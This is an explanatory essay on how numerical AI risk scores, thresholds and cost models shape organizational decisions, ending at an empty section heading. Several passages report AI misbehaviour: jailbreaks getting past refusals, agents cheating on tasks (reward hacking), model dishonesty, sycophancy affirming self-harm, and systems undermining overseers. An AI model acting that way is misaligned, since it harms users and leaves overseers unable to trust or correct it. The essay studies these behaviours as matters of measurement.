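# How putting numbers on AI risk changes accountability and attention inside organizations

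## What is an AI risk score?

An AI risk score is a number, ordered level or grade that expresses how dangerous an AI system, or a particular use of it, is. Companies that build AI models publish such scores when they release a model, and outside testers and pressure groups publish their own. The practice is recent. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), a paper from IBM Research, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards found that the rules then available for AI were mainly qualitative, telling organizations which procedures to follow and document but not what to measure or what result would be good enough. Moving from such qualitative descriptions to numbers is called quantification.

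*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that risk assessments help determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. The people who make those decisions have seldom run the tests themselves and see the results as a score.

### Risk, hazard and capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over a hundred experts helped to shape, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A risk figure means little unless it also specifies who bears the harm and over what period. A steady 1% chance of a serious accident each year comes to about a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a chatbot gives its user bad medical advice puts that user at risk, while the same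 chance that a model helps somebody start an epidemic endangers people who may never have touched a computer.

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well it performs it under given conditions. For example, troubleshooting a virology experiment is a capability, and a would-be poisoner's use of a model that can do it is a hazard. The risk also depends on how many such people there are, whether the model refuses to help them, whether its advice works in a laboratory, and how many people would fall ill. When the danger comes from the AI system's own behavior, Casper and Mindermann add propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses a dangerous capability.

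Many published scores measure a capability or the strength of a safeguard, but people then call them risk scores.

### Five kinds of score

The simplest kind of score is a measured rate, which is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, held reports on 78 models in early December 2026. One of its benchmarks (standardized tests) measures how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, obtain help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Because zero on this scale means no failures, the two rates can be compared as a ratio, and Neon's safeguards failed about four times as often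 as Astra's on this test.

Each score gives the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so the fourfold gap between Astra and Neon can shrink to very little when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76% chance of getting through at least once against Astra and over 99% against Neon. Real attackers learn as they go, so the true figures will differ.

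An ordinal level is a rank such as low, medium or high. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" level of risk that their models could help with biological weapons. "High" is worse than "medium", and that is all the word conveys; how much worse, it leaves open. (The wording is also a failure to exclude something, which is weaker than a finding that the risk is high.)

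When an event has rarely or never happened, there is little to count, so analysts use a modelled probability, built up from parts, or an elicited one, drawn from expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. To get the probability of a chain of events, analysts multiply the probabilities of each step. If one in five attackers gets into a network, and one in ten of those reaches the payment system, then one in fifty attackers reaches the payment system. The multiplication is just as valid when both inputs are guesses, and a reader can't tell from the result that they were.

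An AI risk score can be a sum of money, calculated by multiplying the probability of a harm by the loss it would cause. The cyberattack models use four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and the harm when they do. In an invented example, ten attackers who each strike twenty times a year, succeed one time in twenty and do $500,000 of damage per success cost their victims $5 million a year. Organizations can add and average such figures and compare them with the price of a safeguard. But the same $5 million could mean one ruined firm or 5,000 households that each lose $1,000. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), insurers' methods also work well for harms that convert easily into money but can miss those that arise from interactions between risks or from systemic factors that are hard to quantify.

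The last type of score is the composite grade, which combines many judgements into one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit organization, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, and converts between letters and numbers on the American grade-point scale. In July 2026 Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66 points, OpenAI a C with 2.28 and Google DeepMind a C with 2.01. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points and got the same letter as a company 0.27 points behind. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety". The index grades companies' conduct, so it is only indirect evidence of how dangerous their models are.

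Composites also come as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median company's written safety plan scored 18% of the available marks on a list of criteria. A plan that scored 36% would have twice the marks, but it wouldn't necessarily make its company twice as safe.

### Why levels do not average

The usual account of which arithmetic suits which numbers comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). Stevens distinguished nominal scales, which only label things; ordinal scales, which rank them; interval scales, which have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius; and ratio scales, which have equal steps and a true zero, like length. The reasoning, set out in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), is that a measurement usually has several equally legitimate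 numerical forms, and a sound conclusion must hold in all of them. For example, a table that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

If a score only ranks risks, any numbers in the right order are valid. Suppose a company rates two systems in three areas and codes low, medium, high and critical as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A colleague who thinks "critical" is far worse than "high" prefers 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is equally valid because it keeps the same order.

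| | Ratings in three areas | Average with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average with 1, 2, 3, 10 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | low, low, critical | 2.0 | 4.0 | low |
| System B | medium, medium, high | 2.3 | 2.3 | medium |

B is the more dangerous system under the first coding, and A is under the second. Both codings preserve all the information in the ratings, so there is no answer to which system has the higher average danger. The median, or middle rating, is the same rating under every recoding. Stevens's rules allow it, but it is a very poor guide here because it makes A look safer and doesn't reflect the one critical rating in the table.

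Many organizations score a risk by rating its likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. This can give very different risks the same score. A likelihood of 4 with a severity of 2 gives 8, and so does a likelihood of 2 with a severity of 4. If each step of likelihood doubles the chance and each step of severity means ten times as many casualties, the second risk has 25 times the expected casualties of the first.

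Some statisticians do not accept Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that its users ignore both the classic criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Schools routinely average letter grades, and the averages are of some use because schools treat the step from D to C as equal to the step from B to A. The Future of Life Institute does the same and publishes its scale. An average of levels has a meaning once somebody fixes the distances between them, but that meaning depends partly on the person's opinion of how much worse each level is. A committee that averages 1s and 4s without considering those distances has still adopted such an opinion.

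### Proxies and thresholds

A risk score can use a sound scale and still measure the wrong thing. Piorkowski and colleagues consider an outside assessor who examines a finished model without knowing how it was built, much as a home inspector examines a house. They say a metric should capture what it claims to capture, work for different types of model, and give the same value for an unchanged system no matter who measures it. A difference between two models' values should correspond to a meaningful difference in risk, and the value should improve when the model does. A summary score should also be clear to its reader, show how its parts contributed, and take account of how the system will be used.

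The hardest requirement to meet is that a metric measure what it claims to. A metric is at best a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly, and there is usually more than one candidate. Piorkowski and colleagues count over seventy metrics for fairness alone. The search for metrics also shaped their own list of risks. They picked its five entries (accuracy, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and explainability) because usable metrics already existed. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete, though it may be adequate for a model that scores loan applications.

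AI risk scores can measure loss of control only through proxies, because testers cannot let it happen repeatedly and count the cases. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Casper and Mindermann include both systems that actively undermine their overseers and people who passively cede control. Gray Swan classifies a benchmark of reward hacking under loss of control. Testers give agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) ordinary jobs and record how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that xAI uses dishonesty as its proxy, with a framework that requires a rate below 50% on a test called MASK. Cheating and lying could plausibly contribute to a loss of control, but neither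 rate shows whether people could still switch a system off, or would want to by then.

xAI's one in two is a threshold, a value or described capability that should trigger a fixed response once a system reaches it. Some thresholds hold almost everywhere. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of blood sugar, where anything below 140 milligrams per decilitre is normal. Others resemble a safe driving speed, which depends on the road. Thresholds for AI are closer to the driving speed, and the response can be loose as well: the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes points at which a company "may" pause deployment or further development. Behind a threshold stands a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that an organization says it will accept.

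### One number on its way to a decision

A hypothetical company is about to release a model. Its testers make 500 attempts to extract instructions for a nerve agent, and 12 succeed, which is 2.4%. That percentage omits a detail in the transcripts, which show that all 12 successes used the same trick. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 1.4% to 4.1%. The testers also tried only the attacks they could think of. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. They cite OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o model, which missed a degree of sycophancy that led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

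Under company policy, a failure rate below 1% is low, a rate from 1% to 5% is medium, and anything higher is high. The model's 2.4% rate is therefore rated "medium", the same level as the previous model's 1.2%, even though the failure rate has doubled.

The release committee's paper reports the result in one line, "Chemical risk: medium, unchanged." That line omits the trick, the range and the doubling, and it adds the word "risk." The testers measured how often a safeguard fails per attempt. Nobody estimated how many people will try, how many of them could follow the instructions, or how many others would die, and a risk figure requires all three. If the test rate carried over to real use, the safeguard would fail two or three times a year with 100 attempts and 960 times with 40,000, but the line in the paper would be the same in both cases.

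The committee has nineteen other items that morning. It approves the release, and the minutes record the approval. Someone who reads the minutes later cannot tell whether the members weighed a failure rate of about one in forty and accepted it, or saw "medium" and went to the next item.

Putting the 2.4% back without its range would create false precision, meaning the number would be stated more exactly than the evidence allows. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to election polls. Pollsters publish a margin of error, but news reports leave it out, and the public believes that one candidate is ahead when the gap lies within the margin. Similarly, a rival model with 2.1% on the same test would look safer even if the difference lay within the margin of error.

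Although that one line left out a lot, it was still useful to the committee. Its members were never going to read 500 transcripts, and without it they might not have discussed chemical weapons at all. Two questions therefore apply to any AI risk score and the organization that uses it. The first is whether the score helps people understand the danger and make decisions better than a page of prose would, or one of the testers in the room. The second is what the score hides, including dangers such as loss of control, for which nobody yet has a good test.

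## Why do organizations want risk expressed in numbers?

The imaginary release committee accepted a one-line score partly because its members had no time to read 500 transcripts. But saving time doesn't explain why organizations sometimes adopt numerical rules that their own experts oppose. The historian Theodore Porter collected such cases in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and argued that experts commit to following public rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement.

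*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) illustrates the point with income tax. Nobody has found a formula for how much each person should fairly pay. Tax codes still have many rigid rules, because the alternatives are to trust citizens to name their own share or to trust officials to decide case by case. A stranger can check a result that comes from a rule, so Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance". The committee members needed such a technology because they never met the testers.

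### Actuaries and army engineers

In Victorian Britain, some life insurers collected premiums for years and then failed before they could pay claims. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), a blog post on Porter's book, recounts how a parliamentary committee asked actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums from death rates, how the government could recognize a sound company. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms answered that no fixed procedure would do it, because soundness depended on "judgment and discretion" and uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, had told an earlier committee he feared the post of government actuary would go to some gentleman "of high mathematical talents, recently removed from one of our Universities" who had no experience of the business. The actuaries objected to a rule that outsiders could apply without them,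 not to arithmetic, which they did for a living, and they had enough standing to get their way.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, was in a similarly comfortable position at the start of the twentieth century. People usually accepted its figures on its authority alone, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom checked its calculations closely. In 1936 a law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorize construction.

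The law did not say how to count a benefit, and the Corps's opponents did much to force an answer. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism and told Congress that the Corps had ignored how power use varies over the day. Railroads made the Corps explain its forecasts of canal freight and its assumptions about interest rates. Porter writes that these opponents won few disputes, but that their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

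The Corps had even more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the project to the Corps if flood control brought the larger benefit, and to the Bureau if irrigation did. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards, uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another such fight. The agencies recruited academic economists to apply them, and lost some of their independence.

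American accountants made much the same argument as the Victorian actuaries and lost. In the 1920s and 1930s their leaders called accountancy an art of interpretation and said that standardized figures often mislead investors. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standards, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the government from dictating everything. Porter argues that the accountants lost because they were weaker than the actuaries. The three cases fit that explanation, but Porter chose them, and they come from different countries and decades, so they don't show that a profession's strength always determines whether it relies on calculation.

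A number with political origins can still be useful. *Introduction to Benefit–Cost Volume* (2007) credits the Army Corps of Engineers' analyses with great success in reducing wasteful spending. But the Corps had recognized biases in its methods for years before it began to correct them in 1960. By then, a benefit–cost ratio of at least one had acquired "the authority of dogma", in the words of Resources' *Waterway Criteria*.

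Unchecked discretion also harms people. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview (Porter and Florin), Porter warns against idealizing a welfare office whose staff hand out benefits by their own sense of need. They may favour people close to them, and applicants they see as different will do worse, even if nobody intends it. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* links the British habit of settling regulation through private understandings to the "mad cow" epidemic, during which the government failed to build a database of affected herds. Better counting might have helped, whether or not the public trusted the officials.

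### One scale for different harms

In the Kings River dispute, officials had to express dry fields and flooded towns in the same unit. Sociologists call this commensuration. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) define it as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. They analyse it as a form of power and consider what is at stake when somebody calls a thing incommensurable, meaning that it doesn't belong on the scale.

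Suppose a dam would save a town $3 million a year in flood damage but put a valley under water. Analysts can enter the valley's farmland at its market price and the village graveyard at the cost of moving the coffins. Officials can then use the ratio of benefits to costs to compare the dam with a canal 500 miles away. But a villager who says the valley is not for sale gives the analysts no figure to enter. They can leave the objection out or treat it as a request for a higher price, which is not what the villager meant. Either way, the calculation omits the objection, even if every entry is accurate.

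*The Challenge of Quantification* (Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues, 2023), a review of the scholarship, describes how quantification generally draws attention to issues that can be measured and away from others. People also change their behaviour once somebody measures it, which sociologists call reactivity. The review adds that contesting a number usually takes another number, which ordinary citizens lack the resources to produce. The railroads could send experts to question the Corps's freight forecasts, but the villagers probably could not.

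AI companies have also begun to put different kinds of harm side by side. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI, which sets a limit for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If the human and financial harms in each definition are equally bad, xAI's implies about $10 million per death, and OpenAI's implies roughly $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. The companies may only have meant to list two kinds of disaster, but anyone who used these definitions to decide which of two incidents was worse would need an exchange rate of this sort. People could also lose the ability to correct an AI system for months before anyone died or lost money, and a count of deaths or dollars would not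 include that loss.

An organization that refuses to measure different risks on a common scale still makes trade-offs between them. A company that pays for protection against cyberattacks and postpones work on protection against biological weapons has weighed one danger against the other, even if nobody wrote down the weights. Writing them down at least lets critics challenge them.

### The modellers' case

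In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the practical arguments for quantifying AI risk. Most of them work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They define risk modelling as writing out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. They think decision-makers need both the steps and the estimates, because the steps alone don't let them weigh trade-offs.

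The first argument for numerical estimates is that they let a decision-maker rank scenarios by size and likelihood and weigh a risk against a product's benefits. They also allow comparison with industries such as nuclear power, where quantitative analysis is routine. Britain's National Risk Register already plots pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart, although it uses broad bands of likelihood and impact.

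Numbers can also show where a safeguard would do the most good. Suppose an AI model raises a fraudster's chance of fooling an employee from 10% to 30%, and the chance of then moving the money from 50% to 55%. An assessor writing without numbers could accurately report that the model helps with both steps. The figures show that it triples the chance of success at the first step and barely changes it at the second, so a company that can afford only one safeguard should probably put it at the first step.

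Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. If two analysts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 10%, they can break their estimates into steps and may find that they disagree on only one. They can then look for evidence on that step, such as past incidents or uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI model's help. They can also attach a confidence level to each estimate.

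Numbers may also make a limit enforceable, because a regulator who had only the word "severe" to enforce would have to argue about its meaning each time. Touzet and colleagues sketch a process in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset tolerances before certifying an AI system for release.

The evidence that quantifying risk makes people safer is weaker than the arguments for doing it. Touzet and colleagues point to large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, which they attribute partly to risk modelling. But those industries had decades of accidents to learn from, and developers of advanced AI have no such record. All five industries in their survey also demand firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events, rather than relying on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues don't claim that quantitative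 estimates are more accurate than qualitative ones, and they warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. The arguments about comparison, priorities and disagreement still hold, because a rough estimate can show where two analysts differ. The argument for enforceable limits is weaker. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the choice of assumptions can determine whether a developer meets a fixed limit, as the two agencies on the Kings River knew.

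### Graders who ask for a number

SaferAI also grades companies on whether they state such limits. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and containing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. SaferAI's researchers scored each policy from 0% to 100% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and later revised. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A policy that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%.

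Part of SaferAI's mark depends on risk tolerance. Its ideal is a limit that specifies a probability, a severity and a period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The table lists the criteria on risk tolerance and any others that explicitly call for numbers. The shares of the mark come from multiplying SaferAI's weights together.

| What the company must set out | Share of all marks | Best score | Companies with 0% |
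|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerance for each risk, at least in words | 2.3% | 75% (Meta) | 0 of 12 |
| A probability for each tolerance | 2.3% | 10% (Meta, OpenAI, Magic) | 9 of 12 |
| Both probability and severity as numbers | 2.3% | 0% | 12 of 12 |
| How it seeks public or regulators' views on its tolerance | 0.9% | 10% (Google DeepMind) | 11 of 12 |
| Reasons for any departure from other industries' norms | 0.9% | 0% | 12 of 12 |
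| Numerical warning thresholds, such as a test score | 2.2% | 25% (four companies) | 4 of 12 |
| Numerical standards for security against theft | 0.9% | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | 0.9% | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 of 12 |

A quantified tolerance accounts for about 4.7% of the marks, and all the explicitly numerical criteria together account for about 8.6%. If Anthropic had published a perfect set of numerical tolerances and changed nothing else, its score would have risen from 34% to about 39%. A bias towards numbers therefore explains little of the low totals. Most companies also scored badly on criteria that don't involve numbers, such as having a senior executive responsible for risk.

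SaferAI argues that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't examine it. It adds that publishing a tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Google DeepMind's framework once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a worrying acceleration in AI research, but the next version mentions only substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Outsiders could try to test the first wording against evidence but would struggle to test the second. SaferAI accepts that such changes may reflect learning, but outsiders can't tell unless the company publishes an explanation.

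These marks assess only published documents, so a company could earn full marks for a tolerance that was far too lax and none for strict limits it kept private. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that SaferAI graded. SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third. Three of the evaluation's authors also signed the modellers' paper, so the marks for quantified tolerance apply that paper's argument and do not independently support it.

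### Pressure from outside or use inside

On the public record, usefulness explains AI companies' test scores much better than it explains the demand for risk tolerances. Companies produce many test results, which engineers need to compare one version of a model with the next. A manager weighing risk against benefit would also need to know how much risk the company accepts. If usefulness were the main reason for quantifying, companies would calculate that figure without being asked. None has published it as a probability and a severity, although some may have figures that they keep private. The demand for tolerances comes largely from graders and others who want to hold the companies to a stated limit.

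Distrust has not yet produced those tolerances either, and Porter's history suggests why. The Corps could not build a flood-control project until it had found a ratio above one. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, instead allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer "severe" to "one in a thousand", since a precise promise is easier to break. Executives also keep the final decisions. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks", and the Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded left the ultimate determination to the chief executive and one other officer. In this respect the companies are closer to the Victorian actuaries than to the Corps, because they can still answer that the matter requires judgement without having to show a ratio first.

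Inside a large company, however, the people who distrust a judgement may be colleagues. A safety team often has to persuade executives who want to release a product and can't check the team's work. Di Fiore and colleagues quote Porter's remark that objectivity "lends authority to officials who have very little of their own", which could describe such a team. A number may also protect the team's members from secondary risk, the danger to their own reputation and legal position if something goes wrong. The Corps used its figures to satisfy critics, but The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* notes that they also helped it justify rejecting projects it didn't want to build. A safety team could likewise use a failure rate to justify rejecting a model, provided that executives had agreed beforehand what rate was too high.

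## How is a probability of AI harm calculated?

A safety team that wants to stop a release because of the damage it would do, and not just because of a bad test score, has to estimate that damage from the score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for doing so. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, used these steps with outside specialists to build the nine cyberattack models. For each kind of attack, they estimated how much money victims would lose in an average year if attackers had no AI, and how much they would lose if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

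In a hypothetical example, criminals launch 200 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, locking the firms' files and demanding payment. If 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, the ten successful attacks cause $20 million in losses a year. A new AI model then lets the criminals launch 300 attacks a year and raises their success rate to 6%. Now 18 attacks succeed, and annual losses rise to $36 million. The extra $16 million is the marginal risk, the part that AI adds.

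Anyone can check that multiplication. It is much harder to find the numbers to multiply.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

Modellers begin by deciding which attacks to study. Murray and colleagues combine lists of attackers, targets and methods, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and then narrow these to nine. They drop near-duplicates and implausible cases, such as a hobbyist who shuts down a power station. They favour attacks that have happened often and keep only those in which they expect AI to make a difference.

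The modellers then break each attack into parts that somebody can estimate. The chance of success usually has to be broken down the most. They do this with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. The invented 5% might come from three tactics: 25% of attacks get into the firm's network, 40% of those reach the important files, and half of those lock the files before anybody notices. If AI helps only with getting in, and raises that figure from 25% to 30%, the overall chance of success rises from 5% to 6%.

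Each percentage has to describe attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all firms are careless, and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each step at one of them. The other half are careful, and the chance there is 10%. The average across all firms is 50% per step, and multiplying that over three steps gives 12.5%. But the true chance of completing all three is 36.5%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably inside a careless firm. An expert who gives the all-firms average for each step makes the attack look about a third as likely as it is.

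The modellers then estimate a baseline, which is what the attack cost before criminals made much use of AI. They take figures from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. These often conflict, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims prefer not to publicize break-ins. A specialist reviews every baseline. To test whether the review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one reviewer.

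To include AI in the model, the modellers need a measure of what an AI system can do. They reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and measure an AI system's ability by the hardest task it can complete.

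There is no data on how many more firms a gang would break into if its AI could solve a particular puzzle, so the modellers ask specialists to estimate it, a method called expert elicitation that the nuclear industry also uses. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. Experienced forecasters then lead a group discussion of the answers, and everyone answers again. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model of ransomware against small firms had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to supply about 200 numbers per round.

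That takes weeks, and human experts estimated the effects of AI in only that one model. For the other eight, the modellers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible ones.

The last step is to work out how the experts' doubts about the inputs affect the answer, which modellers call propagating uncertainty. Suppose each of the three inputs behind the $36 million estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true loss would be about $1.3 million ($36 million divided by 27) if all three are too high by that much, and $972 million ($36 million multiplied by 27) if all three are too low.

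Three errors are seldom all in the same direction, so those extremes overstate the uncertainty. Modellers find a more realistic range with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from an expert's range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats the process many times. If a threefold error either way covers 90% of the possibilities for each input, and the errors are unrelated, then 90% of the simulated losses fall between about $5 million and $240 million.

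The average of those losses is about $70 million, nearly double the original figure, because an error upwards adds more dollars than the same error downwards removes. A company could use the same judgements to report either a middle estimate of $36 million or an expected loss of $70 million.

The comparison between a world with AI and one without it is less sensitive to error. If the modellers overestimate the cost of an attack threefold, the $20 million and the $36 million are both three times too high, but AI still adds 80%. That 80% depends only on the two estimates of what AI changes, though these have the least evidence behind them.

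Murray and colleagues want the method to support claims such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Expected damage is an average, so an attack that succeeds once in twenty years and causes $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $50 million a year, even though the damage in any single year is either zero or $1 billion. The simulation shows how unsure the experts are about that average, but not how bad a bad year could be. The modellers accept that they probably underestimate risks in which rare disasters cause much of the damage.

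### What the nine models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares attackers who have no AI with attackers who have the best AI of October 2025, which could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the table, the attackers' skill ranges from 1, for hobbyists, to 5, for the most capable states.

| Kind of attack | Attackers' skill | Expected yearly loss with 2025 AI |
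|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 1 | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding websites with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
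| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases, and rose further when the modellers assumed an AI system that could complete every task in both benchmarks. The modellers had picked attacks in which they expected AI to help, so this result doesn't show how often AI would increase losses from cyberattacks in general. The largest increase was for email fraud, but neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people, so the AI estimators had to infer that from its skill at hacking.

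The two decreases may be partly due to the estimation method. The AI estimators reasoned that the AI tools of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which can lower an average by itself. If an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, its average cost is $5.9 million. An estimator who replaces that with a narrow range around $2 million has doubled the usual cost but cut the average by about two thirds.

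Human and AI estimators both assessed ransomware attacks on small firms. The AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If one estimator is 70% lower than another on attackers, attempts and damage, its total is about one thirty-seventh of the other's. The humans expected a much larger rise in losses, in some cases more than ten times larger, and nobody knows which group was closer.

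The human experts also had lapses. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An expert whose guess is far from everybody else's should arguably be less sure of it. The modellers checked whether the experts were less sure in such cases by correlating each expert's distance from the group with the width of that expert's ranges. The correlations ran from 0.08, which is almost nothing, to 0.8.

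The ranges around the published results cover only the middle half of the simulated values, so by the modellers' own reckoning there is an even chance that the truth lies outside them. In the human experts' estimates, a few very large values pulled the average above the whole range, and fewer than a quarter of the simulated values were as high as the average.

Some assumptions make the estimated losses too high. The modellers assume that attackers can get round every safeguard on an AI system and that defenders carry on as before. Other choices make the estimates too low, such as omitting entirely new kinds of attack. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions and suggests using them to set priorities. That seems reasonable for comparing the steps within one attack. The figures are less reliable for ranking the nine attacks, because the AI estimators supplied most of them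 and may have been further off for some attacks than for others.

### One conversation or one year

All nine models measure losses per year. A company could measure harm per conversation and get a far smaller number from the same facts.

The EU AI Act also defines risk by probability and severity, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that the Act doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. It could be the probability that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm, or that at least one interaction does so during the year.

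Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death in any one conversation. The chance that a conversation causes no death is then 0.999999999. For a billion independent conversations, the chance of no deaths is 0.999999999 multiplied by itself a billion times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one death is about 63%. After five billion conversations, it is over 99%. If the conversations are not independent, for example because a faulty update affects millions of them at once, deaths will cluster, with more years that have no deaths and some that have many more.

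Murray and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator also uses a one-in-a-billion figure, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet that flies 30 million hours a year at exactly that rate has about a 3% annual chance of such a failure. The same figure is strict for the fleet but lax for the chatbot because people talk to the chatbot so often.

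A company can also get a low number by collecting little data. If it treats probability purely as an observed frequency, it can report zero when no harm appears in its data, and a small dataset has a good chance of containing none. But 1,000 conversations without harm are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3 million harms in a billion conversations. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation keeps a system in a lower category. The Act gives companies an opportunity to do this by letting them argue that a system in one of its listed high-risk areas poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

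They also object to measuring risk only by multiplying probability by severity. A one-in-ten-million chance of a million deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a single death both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but few people would regulate them the same way. On their reading, the Act puts severity first, banning some uses outright because of how badly they could interfere with people's rights, and considers probability afterwards.

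### Bands instead of exact figures

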